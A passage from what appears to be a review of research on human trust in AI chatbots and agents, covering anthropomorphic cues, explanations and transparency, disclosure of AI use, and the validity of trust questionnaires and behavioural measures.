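*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested three of these cues in an online experiment with 1,256 people, most of them in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. The chatbot had either the name David or a bot name with a number, its picture showed either a man or a computer, and its writing style was either warm and conversational or distant and procedural. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations.

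The writing style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, raising its human-likeness score by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised the score by 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name made almost no difference. None of the cues, alone or combined, had a significant effect on cognitive or emotional trust.

Yet people who thought the chatbot was more human-like did trust it more. The correlation was 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for emotional trust, which fits the view that human likeness matters more for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues infer that the cues raise trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. But they assigned only the cues at random, not how human the chatbot seemed to each person. Someone who liked its advice may have rated it as both more human and more trustworthy. People who readily see human qualities in objects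 may also be more trusting.

The fully human-like version seemed more human than the fully machine-like one by 0.35 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.59 were causal, that difference would raise emotional trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.59), a small effect by the usual convention. With about 157 people using each version, a direct comparison of the two would miss an effect that small slightly more than half the time. The experiment therefore does not rule out a small effect, but it makes it unlikely that a photograph, a name and a friendly style would greatly change people's trust in a financial adviser.

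Reani and colleagues review earlier experiments that found clearer effects. In one, by Morana and colleagues, people had more trusting beliefs about an investment chatbot when it was more human-like. In another, by Cohn and colleagues, people who saw a language model as more human-like thought its information was more accurate, and then saw less risk in the possible consequences of misinformation.

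Human likeness can also make people more cautious. Kim and McGill put human-like eyes on gambling machines, which raised the perceived risk for people who felt powerless and lowered it for people who felt powerful. People may suspect that a human-like machine wants their money. A user who suspects that her shopping agent earns a commission might be more suspicious of a charming assistant with a human name than of an order form.

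Reani and colleagues found something similar when they compared people who knew more and less about finance. Among those who knew little, each extra point of perceived human likeness was associated with a drop of about 0.09 points in the perceived risk of following the advice, through higher cognitive trust. Among those who knew a lot, the drop through cognitive trust was about 0.06 points, but a separate rise of 0.16 points in perceived risk outweighed it. A human-like adviser may therefore reassure the people least able to judge its advice and make better-informed people more wary.

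These differences are small, and the full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. Participants also rated their own knowledge with a single question and did not invest any money. Perceived risk in the 1995 model excludes doubts about the trustee, but Reani and colleagues asked how risky it would be to follow this adviser's recommendation. Someone who doubts the adviser's competence will naturally call its advice risky, so part of the link between trust and risk comes from how the question was worded.

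### Whether social cues tell the user anything

The main objection to these cues is that a developer can add them to a bad system as easily as to a good one. A warm writing style does not improve an agent's choice of shops, but a user who believes because of it that the agent wishes her well may stop checking orders she should check. Reani and colleagues warn that human-like cues can lead people to credit AI with more competence and benevolence than it has. Deng and colleagues add that people can become attached to a robot and may grieve if they lose it. The same attachment could keep a user with an agent that regularly overcharges her.

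But some cues convey useful information. If a robot looks at the cup it is about to pick up, a person nearby can move her hand out of the way. If an agent avoids a brand of shoes because its user returned the last pair, it shows that it remembers her preferences, which is a reason to trust it to choose her shoes. Both cues depend on what the system is doing or has done, whereas a pat on the hand would feel the same whether the counsellor's advice was good or bad.

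An agent's wording can be informative in the same way. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its orders right, and writes "I'm not sure about this one" before 60% of its mistakes but only 10% of its correct orders. In 100 orders, it will flag 6 of the 10 mistakes and 9 of the 90 correct orders. A flagged order is therefore wrong 40% of the time (6 out of 15), and an unflagged one about 5% of the time (4 out of 85). The user can concentrate on the 15 flagged orders and still catch most of the mistakes. If the agent instead flagged 10% of its mistakes and 10% of its correct orders, it would sound just as modest, but its warnings wouldn't help the user decide which orders to check.

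A developer can judge a cue by whether it changes when the system is more likely to be wrong. Cheerfulness rarely does, and it can distract the user from more useful information. Kennedy and colleagues cite a study in which people remembered less of a message about healthy eating when a virtual character delivered it than when they read it on paper. If shopping agents have the same effect, the approval screen for a $3,000 wedding order should omit the plush toy and show the price and return policy.

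## Transparency and explanations

Before approving an AI agent's $3,000 order for wedding flowers, a user may want to know how the agent ranks florists, why it chose this one, or how often it gets such orders wrong. The florist may want to know whether a program wrote the email he received. Researchers call all of this transparency, but people learn something different from each kind of information, and each could change their trust differently.

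General information about how a system works covers its rules, its data and the interests it serves. A user who learns that her agent takes no commission has some reason to believe in its benevolence and integrity, even for orders she never checks.

An explanation of an output concerns a single decision, such as an AI agent's choice of florist. Good reasons may raise the user's opinion of the agent's ability. However, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation usually supports its answer without necessarily describing how the model arrived at it. The user may therefore learn very little about the agent, even from an explanation that is informative about florists.

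Information about reliability tells users how often the system is right, or how certain it is about a particular answer. It should raise users' trust if they expected too little of the system and lower it if they expected too much. It only describes the system's ability, so a 95% success rate at finding flowers would not reassure a user who worries about commissions.

Finally, someone may disclose only that AI was used. The florist then learns nothing about how good the agent is, and he may change his opinion of the customer instead.

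### The average link between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found an average correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. They call this correlation moderate in their summary, but it is weak on the scale they use. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

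The results also varied a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, and that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.095 (a variance of 0.009). If the true correlations are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. A developer therefore can't tell from the average whether explainability and trust will be linked in a given product.

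Part of the problem is that the average combines different kinds of explanation and different measures of trust. It is also unclear what some of the studies contributed to it. Atf and Lewis set out to exclude qualitative research, such as interviews, but describe 30 of the 90 studies as qualitative, and such studies do not normally produce a correlation.

Explanations may correlate with trust without causing it. In a thesis on government transparency, Ripamonti found that observational studies often link transparency with trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results. One reason is that many observational studies take both measures from the same source. People who like their government may call it both open and trustworthy, and people who like a chatbot may do the same.

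### How the system works and why it fails

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

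Knowing why a machine fails could help people decide when to follow it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a similar aid that scanned pictures for contrasts suggesting a human being. Someone who knows this might guess that shadows could fool the aid, and trust it less in pictures full of shadows. But the 2003 result suggests that people also treat the explanation as an excuse. If an agent warns that it sometimes misreads pack sizes, its user should start checking them, and she is worse off if the warning only makes her more forgiving about the extra milk.

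Telling people how reliable the aid was did not stop them from relying on it too much either. In one experiment in the 2001 report, participants learned that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then saw each picture for about three quarters of a second, followed by the aid's verdict. They made errors on 27% of the pictures that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which suggests that its verdicts influenced them. The stated accuracy made no difference to their over-reliance, although people should follow an aid that is right 60% of the time much less readily than one that is right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that feedback after every picture might have worked better than a figure given near the start.

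In related experiments, participants saw the aid's decision only after recording their own, and they relied on the aid too little. They chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. The comparison is between separate experiments, but it suggests that the timing of a machine's advice can matter more than people's knowledge of its accuracy.

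More information can also reduce trust. The idea in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw the original and adjusted figures.

Kizilcec tested this with 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for harsh or inaccurate graders. One group saw only the final grade, a second also read how the algorithm worked, and a third read the same description and saw the individual grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Everyone then answered questions, which he combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

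| Information shown | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Plus the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plus the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concludes that describing the procedure restored the trust of disappointed learners and that further detail reduced it. The table supports a more cautious reading. The gap between disappointed and satisfied learners narrowed by 1.18 points when they read about the procedure, but 0.48 points of that came from lower scores among the satisfied. If the groups were of similar size, the evidence for this drop is about as strong as for the rise among the disappointed, because satisfied learners' scores varied less. Transparency had no significant effect overall.

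The trust score also included a question about how well learners understood the grading. An explanation can raise scores on that question without making learners more willing to be vulnerable. The learners had something to lose because their certificates depended on the grades, but by the time they answered, they could no longer choose whether the system graded them.

### Explanations of a particular answer

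In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions after seeing the answer of an invented chatbot called Theta. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, they agreed with 67% of its correct answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, raising agreement to 78% for correct answers and 83% for wrong ones.

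Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier.

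In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen because people would find them hard to check for themselves. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and some groups saw the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering.

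| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the AI's full reasoning accepted more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. This result does not support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and arguments on both sides lowered it, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

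The cases in which people found the full reasoning helpful are more concerning. They accepted 87% of the answers in these cases, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. But some people may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning an AI shows them. Each of 800 participants saw one moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict on it, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had introduced an error into some of the explanations. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it contained an invented detail, but in only 39% when it left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations.

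Participants then rated whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, which comes fairly close to willingness to be vulnerable, although nothing depended on their answer. Trust correlated with agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82), and Park and colleagues infer that people often trust flawed reasoning because they like its conclusion. Errors still lowered trust, which averaged 3.23 on a seven-point scale for sound reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing and 2.22 when a detail was invented. The missing step may have lowered trust less because some readers didn't notice it.

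When the system used a confident tone, the odds that people reported an error fell by about 39%, but their trust in the system did not change. People can therefore become less critical of an AI's reasoning without becoming more willing to depend on the AI.

Developers can also write displayed reasoning to influence users. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed either no thoughts, emotionally supportive thoughts, or thoughts that suggested expertise. Their ratings of its trustworthiness and empathy differed between the three versions. Thoughts written this way are more like a friendly writing style than a record of how the system reached its answer.

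### Disclosing that AI was used

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in thirteen experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma*, that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed a person's use of AI.

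In all three examples, the trustee was the person or firm that used the AI. A student might consider the grading program perfectly accurate and still think less of a professor who didn't read her essay. The results therefore do not show that people trust an AI system less when it is more transparent.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, make the same distinction. They apply the 1995 definition to trust in people who use AI. Their example is a personnel manager who tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. In their experiments, people who disclosed using AI seemed less typical in how they worked, less committed to the work and less authentic, and these impressions explained the loss of trust. Commitment and authenticity are close to benevolence and integrity. They left competence out of this explanation because disclosure can suggest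 either high or low competence. The manager may be getting better results with ChatGPT, or she may be relying on it because she lacks the skill.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures of AI use in news writing reduced readers' trust, depending partly on how detailed they were. Readers wanted more transparency even though it could make them trust the article less.

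For the user of an AI agent, disclosure matters mainly when the agent writes to other people. If a customer tells her florist that an agent wrote her emails, he may think she doesn't care much about the flowers, but he will probably think worse of her if he finds out on his own.

### Whether transparency produces trust or replaces it

Transparency makes monitoring easier, but trust as defined in 1995 does not depend on being able to monitor. Suppose the agent shows quotes from three florists next to its choice. The user can see in seconds whether the choice is reasonable, so she may approve the order without trusting the agent any more than before.

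Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti (2023), in *Trust in AI*, explain how transparency could produce trust. People want to reduce their uncertainty about others, so the more a user knows about how a system works, the better she can predict it and the more she will trust it. They expect a medium amount of information to work best, because too much is tiring to process. Their paper describes planned experiments and reports no results. Predictability is not enough for trust, so what the user learns about the system also has to be good.

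In the 1995 model, transparency could lead her to approve the order by raising her trust or by lowering the risk she perceives. In the earlier example, her trust was 5 and the perceived risk of the wedding order was 8. If the quotes and the return policy let her catch any serious mistake before paying, the perceived risk might fall to 4, and she would approve the order with her trust still at 5. Or months of good quotes might raise her trust to 9, and she would approve it even at the original risk.

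These two users behave identically until the developer removes the quotes, after which only the second continues as before. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations for the users' behavior by removing the transparency, but the experiments on explanations described above did not do this.

Some results suggest that explanations raise trust more by changing what people believe about a system than by helping them check its output. Dzindolet and colleagues' account of why the aid might err raised trust, even though it could not show anyone whether a particular picture contained a soldier. Kizilcec's description of the algorithm also did not let learners check their own grades, so if it restored the trust of disappointed learners, it must have done so by changing what they believed about the system. The individual grades made checking easier, but disappointed learners who saw them had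 the lowest trust of all.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources seem to have replaced some of people's trust in the AI's answer with trust in the linked material. Adding links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% of the time for those who had links but didn't open them. One participant wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." Similarly, participants in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) were willing to rely on an answer if they could inspect the data behind it, and they did extra checking when the chatbot's reasoning was unclear or inconsistent.

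However, people often don't check the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, but links still made people more confident in their final answers. Some wrote that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. It is sensible to give more credence to a human adviser who offers his records for inspection, because he risks being caught if they are false, but a chatbot runs no such risk when it adds a citation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

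Explanations can also discourage checking. When Theta gave a correct answer without sources, participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question in 71% of responses. With an explanation, this fell to 28%, and the drop was about as large when the answer was wrong. The explanations seem to have satisfied people without giving them a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that fits neither explanation. In the study, 26 researchers edited scientific text written by an LLM, using two interfaces. One gave ordinary source citations, while the other showed which of the LLM's claims the source papers supported, which had no support, and what the LLM had left out. The detailed interface lowered the researchers' trust (d = 0.44), but they changed the text about as much with either interface. If the evidence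 had replaced trust, they should have used it to correct more of the text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the researchers kept relying on the LLM to avoid mentally tiring work. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing.

The contrast between producing trust and replacing it rests on the assumption that people check because they lack trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions this assumption for everyday chatbot use, where people can often check a fact quickly, and notes that earlier work has not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in that setting. A user may glance at the florists' quotes out of habit, as she would at a restaurant bill.

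If so, transparency could replace trust for a single order and still build trust over many. On the first order, the quotes protect the user from a bad choice by an agent she hardly knows. By the fiftieth, she also has a record of the agent's choices, though it made them all while she could see the quotes. She can use that record to decide whether to let the agent order flowers while she is away and can't check. Explanations that merely sound convincing don't give her such a record, however many she reads.

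## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Mayer and colleagues thought that trust itself was the hardest part of their model to measure. A researcher can ask users whether an AI agent is competent and check whether they connected their bank cards to it, but nobody can observe the willingness to be vulnerable that comes between the belief and the action. Mayer and colleagues concluded that researchers would need a survey about this willingness, with separate measures of the beliefs that cause trust and the risks people take.

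*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Yet the most popular questionnaire has no question about willingness to be vulnerable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021) compares existing measures with the 1995 model and notes that only one of the model's six main components is trust itself. The others are causes, context or results, and researchers often measure one of those and call it trust.

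### What the questions ask

A questionnaire consists of statements, called items, which people rate on a scale such as 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The items researchers use to measure trust record at least four different things.

| What the item records | Example | Place in the 1995 model |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about the system | "The system is dependable" | A cause of trust |
| Willingness to depend on it | Being comfortable giving it a critical task without being able to monitor it | Trust |
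| A feeling | "I am wary of the system" | None of its own |
| Experience or use | "I am familiar with the system" | Background, or a result of trust |

Only the willingness item matches the definition, because a user can find an agent dependable and familiar and still refuse to give it her bank card.

Wariness is harder to score, because the definition requires the trustor to recognise the risk. A user who worries about what the agent could do with her card but is willing to hand it over anyway fits the definition better than one who never thought about it. A questionnaire that deducts points for wariness would give the worried user the lower score.

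Some items ask about trust directly, as in "I can trust the system". People may agree because they think the system works, or because they would let it handle their rent payments.

These distinctions may matter more for trust in AI than for trust between colleagues. In a meta-analysis of trust between people at work, the main results were the same whether trust was measured through positive expectations, willingness to be vulnerable, or direct questions about trust. But colleagues who think well of each other usually have to depend on each other too, whereas a user can think well of an AI agent and still answer her email herself.

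### The main questionnaires

In 1999, Roger Mayer and James Davis published a scale, based on the 1995 definition, for measuring employees' trust in their company's top management. It has separate items for ability, benevolence, integrity, propensity and trust. Two of the four trust items measure whether employees would give top management complete control over their future in the company, and whether they would hand over a critical problem without being able to monitor management's actions. Agreeing with either of the other two lowers the trust score. These are about wanting to keep management away from important issues and wishing for "a good way to keep an eye on" it.

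Mayer and Davis used the scale in a small company that was replacing its performance review system. Over nine months, trust in top management rose from 2.87 to 3.24 on a five-point scale among 57 employees who had experienced the new system. Among 22 who had not, it barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.97. None of the three beliefs (ability, benevolence and integrity) rose significantly, which Mayer and Davis took as one sign that trust is distinct from them. This is weak evidence, because the new system's standardised effects were similar (0.20 on trust, 0.19 on benevolence, 0.18 on integrity and 0.15 on ability), even though only the effect on trust was statistically significant. Their analysis of how the items group together is more convincing, because the trust items formed a separate group.

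Willingness items have to mention something the person could lose, so a refusal may reflect the possible loss as well as distrust. Few employees would give anyone complete control over their future, however much they trusted them. Similarly, a user who trusts her agent equally with the groceries and the wedding order may still agree to one and refuse the other. A researcher can compare two agents fairly by asking about the same task and the same sum for both. To find out how much of a refusal comes from distrust and how much from the possible loss, the researcher also has to ask how risky the task seems.

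The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). They asked people to rate how closely various words were related to trust and distrust, rather than starting from a theory of trust. They then grouped similar words and turned the groups into 12 statements about "the system". Seven of these express beliefs, for example that the system is reliable, has integrity or is deceptive. Three are closer to feelings (confident, suspicious and wary), one is about familiarity, and one is "I can trust the system".

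The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in an online collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates Jian and colleagues' scale at 46% because its development met 6 of the reviewers' 13 criteria. Jian and colleagues did not define trust or report tests of reliability or validity. They tested single words, but it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements.

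Madsen and Gregor (2000) asked experienced computer users what made them trust a computer. Their 25-item questionnaire covers perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Chancey and colleagues (2017) later adapted it to fit Lee and See's theory by treating reliability as performance, understandability as process and faith as purpose. Faith is a weak match for purpose, because a user can have faith in an agent without knowing why its developer built it.

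The scale that McKnight and colleagues published in 2011 measures beliefs about functionality, reliability and helpfulness. Like the theory behind it, the scale does not account for an agent that works well but serves somebody else's interests. Moritz Körber's 19-item questionnaire partly fills this gap. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its items, which include "The developers are trustworthy" alongside statements about the system itself. Another item, "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", is closer to a measure of general propensity to trust than of trust in any one system.

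*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) presents the Trust of Automated Systems Test, a nine-item scale for military systems that covers understanding and performance. A high score for understanding does not imply trust, because what users understand about a system may give them reason to distrust it.

Researchers have also written scales specifically for AI. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) uses 27 pairs of opposite descriptions and asks people to mark where the AI falls between them. People's answers divided the pairs into two groups, which the researchers named cognitive and affective (emotional) trust. They then tested the scale on AI agents, varying how much trust the agent was meant to inspire and whether it was meant to do so through reasoning or feeling. Each change affected both scores. So although the two groups of pairs may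 measure different things, a high affective score does not show that a user's trust came from emotion.

With so many scales, two of them can use the same word in different senses or have different names for one concept. Yosef Razin and Karen Feigh (2024) therefore mapped the terms in the best-established questionnaires for trust in machines onto one another.

### Reliability, factors and validity

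Researchers judge a questionnaire by three kinds of test. Reliability is about consistency. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, runs from 0 to 1 in practice and rises when people answer the items alike. For k items of equal spread with an average correlation of r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Adding items raises alpha even if the average correlation between items stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.57, alpha is 0.80 for three items and 0.94 for twelve.

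Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items that people answer in similar ways. If people who call a system reliable also tend to call it dependable, but their answers about deception follow a different pattern, the analysis will suggest two underlying factors. Researchers have to name the factors themselves by reading the items in each group.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Twelve versions of "The system is fast" would be highly reliable but would not measure trust. Researchers look for indirect evidence of validity, such as whether scores rise when a system is better, correlate with related attitudes, and predict what people intend to do.

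In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) carried out such tests on the Jian scale. In two studies with 270 people each, participants read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that performed well or badly, or acted with more or less integrity. Trust scores were much higher for the better version every time (d = 1.5 or more). They also predicted whether participants intended to use the application, and statistical models that included them explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions.

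The items for intention included "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is closer to a willingness to depend on the system than anything in the Jian scale. In the terms of the 1995 model, McGrath and colleagues mostly found that beliefs predict something like trust, though they present the result as trust predicting intention. The result supports the model, but it does not show that the scale measures trust as the model defines it.

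McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version for when 12 questions would interrupt people too much. Used during a session, it could help catch brief drops in trust that a questionnaire at the end misses. They compared the items on several statistics, including how well each agreed with the rest of the scale, and kept those about confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether people can trust it. The short version has an alpha of 0.97. By the formula above, that requires an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, which means people gave nearly the same answer to all three.

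This way of choosing items favours near-synonyms, and it removed every item about integrity. Scores on the short scale still fell when the assistant acted with less integrity, probably because people who think badly of a system in one respect also rate it lower in others. The developer of a shopping agent could use the scale to discover that users had lost trust, but not whether they objected to its mistakes or its commissions. Choosing items this way also puts those about willingness to be vulnerable at a disadvantage. Someone can sensibly let an agent handle a critical task but refuse it complete control, so answers to these items correlate less strongly. Mayer and Davis found lower reliability for their trust items than earlier research had, and suggested that willingness to be vulnerable might have several dimensions.

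In the studies by McGrath and colleagues, a general tendency to trust machines usually went with trust in the application, but a tendency to trust people mostly did not. Mayer and Davis's items on propensity to trust ask about strangers, salespeople and repairers, so on this evidence such items would be a poor guide to how a new user will approach an AI agent.

### When two scales disagree

A comparison of the Jian scale with Chancey's adaptation suggests that they measure different things. Researchers combined the answers of 129 students from four flight-simulator studies that had used both scales. All the students had worked with an automated alarm that was good but imperfect. The two scales were only weakly related. The positive items in the Jian scale predicted performance, process and purpose to a small or medium extent, and the negative items predicted none of them.

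The choice of scale also affected the results of individual experiments. In one, a harder tracking task lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. In another, students who handled three tasks at once reported more trust than those who handled two, but only on Jian's scale. However, the sample was small for this kind of analysis, and a simple alarm has no obvious motives for the negative items to measure.

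Researchers also often alter the scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the original questionnaire, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They note that what a technology is called affects how people judge it. They made a similar change themselves but retested the scale afterwards, which is rare. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on the Jian scale, likewise warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it.

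In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence that the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings even with its original wording. If the skew adds half a point to everyone's score, it will not affect a comparison between two agents, but it will mislead a developer who takes an average of 4.3 out of 7 to mean that most users trust its product.

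### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Five of the 12 Jian items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the negative items and average all 12. But those correlations came from ratings of words, so they show that the words have opposite meanings but don't rule out a person holding both attitudes towards the same system.

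Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test with AI. Each of the 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. When it failed, the chatbot called the sky brown or the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. The two-factor model passed some of the usual tests of fit, but it scored 0.103 on a common measure of misfit, where researchers look for a value below 0.06. The one-factor model scored 0.157.

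Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, partly because the data included both good and bad systems. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −0.5 among people who watched the same video, so someone who trusted the chatbot less than other viewers did was not necessarily much more suspicious of it.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reviews similar evidence from online banking and shopping, where trust and distrust coexisted, and from websites, where different features affected trust and distrust. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in the Jian scale. In their first study, the item "I am wary of the system" did not clearly belong to either factor, which fits the idea that a person can be wary and still trust. The US Army Research Laboratory (2024) re-analysed its own data on trust in machines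 using a two-factor version of the scale.

McGrath and colleagues nevertheless keep a single score, partly because the 12 items together had an alpha of 0.94. But a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single factor. If the seven positive items correlated at 0.6 with one another, the five negative items did too, and the two groups were uncorrelated, alpha would still be 0.82. Scharowski and colleagues' figures, which they take as evidence of two factors, also imply an overall alpha of about 0.94.

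The main objection to treating trust and distrust as two factors is that the trust items are all worded positively and the distrust items negatively. Some people agree with almost any statement, which raises both scores, and others misread negative statements. Either tendency would weaken the correlation between the scores and produce two factors even if people had only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this. They point out that positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (r = 0.41) than with distrust (r = −0.17), but the emotion items were also worded positively, so a tendency to agree could explain some of that difference. And when the chatbot failed, average trust fell by 2.57 points while average distrust rose by 2.50, much as one would expect if they were opposites. A better test would be to word some trust items negatively and some distrust items positively,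 and see whether the answers grouped by meaning or by wording.

Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. In the 1995 model, trust always concerns a particular task, so this example doesn't show trust and distrust coexisting. A questionnaire that named the task would record the difference without a second dimension for distrust.

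The better reason to report trust and distrust separately is that a single average can hide what users think. Suppose a new user of an AI agent has no real opinion of it, and scores 2 for trust and 2 for distrust. A long-standing user likes the groceries it orders but suspects that it favours certain shops, and scores 4.5 for trust and 5.5 for distrust. When the distrust items are reversed and averaged with the trust items, both users score 3.67. Yet the new user needs some experience of the agent, while the long-standing user needs to know who pays it. Reporting both scores is therefore safer, although researchers have not established that distrust is a separate state of mind.

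### One score for a tool and an agent

In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and concluded that the measure should suit the system. They recommend asking about emotional as well as cognitive trust in human-like assistants, because people are more likely to form something like a relationship with such systems. For a tool, cognitive items matter more. A single questionnaire, however, would let researchers compare trust across different systems, such as a calculator and a human-like assistant.

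Nearly all the studies of highly human-like systems included emotional trust in their definition or questionnaire items, but so did about half of the studies of tools such as spam and fake-news detectors. Thirteen of the 45 studies started from the 1995 definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable, and another thirteen gave no clear definition. The review sorts items into cognitive and emotional ones, so it has no separate category for willingness to depend.

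That review shows what researchers have asked, but not which questions work best. Lankton and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that human-like criteria had more effect for a human-like technology, while system-like criteria had more effect for the other technology. Choung and colleagues' two-factor scale makes the same distinction within one questionnaire by separating human-like trust from trust in functionality. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the related concern that existing surveys, designed for people or for automation, may miss what is particular to teams with an AI member.

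The Jian scale did distinguish good from bad versions of chatbots, vehicles, medical apps and booking services, but that does not by itself make scores comparable between different kinds of system. A broken calculator is neither deceptive nor underhanded, so it gets full marks on both items after reverse scoring. An agent could lose points on the same items for favouring a shop, even though it is far more dependable than the calculator. The difference between their totals would then depend partly on how many questions about motives the scale includes.

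The 1995 model treats beliefs about a tool or an agent as causes of trust, so those beliefs can differ in kind while willingness to be vulnerable means the same for both. A researcher could ask whether someone would let a calculator work out her tax bill, or let an agent file her return, without checking the result when a mistake would cost her $500. The answers would be comparable, but to explain them, the researcher would still need to ask about the calculator's accuracy and about both the agent's accuracy and its motives.

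## Measuring trust through behaviour

A user who gives her AI agent high marks on a questionnaire may still read every email before the agent sends it. Mayer and colleagues proposed measuring trust itself with surveys, but risk taking by what people do. Close monitoring lowers the measure of risk taking because it avoids part of the risk. A user's risk-taking score would therefore rise with each order she let the agent place alone and fall with each one she inspected.

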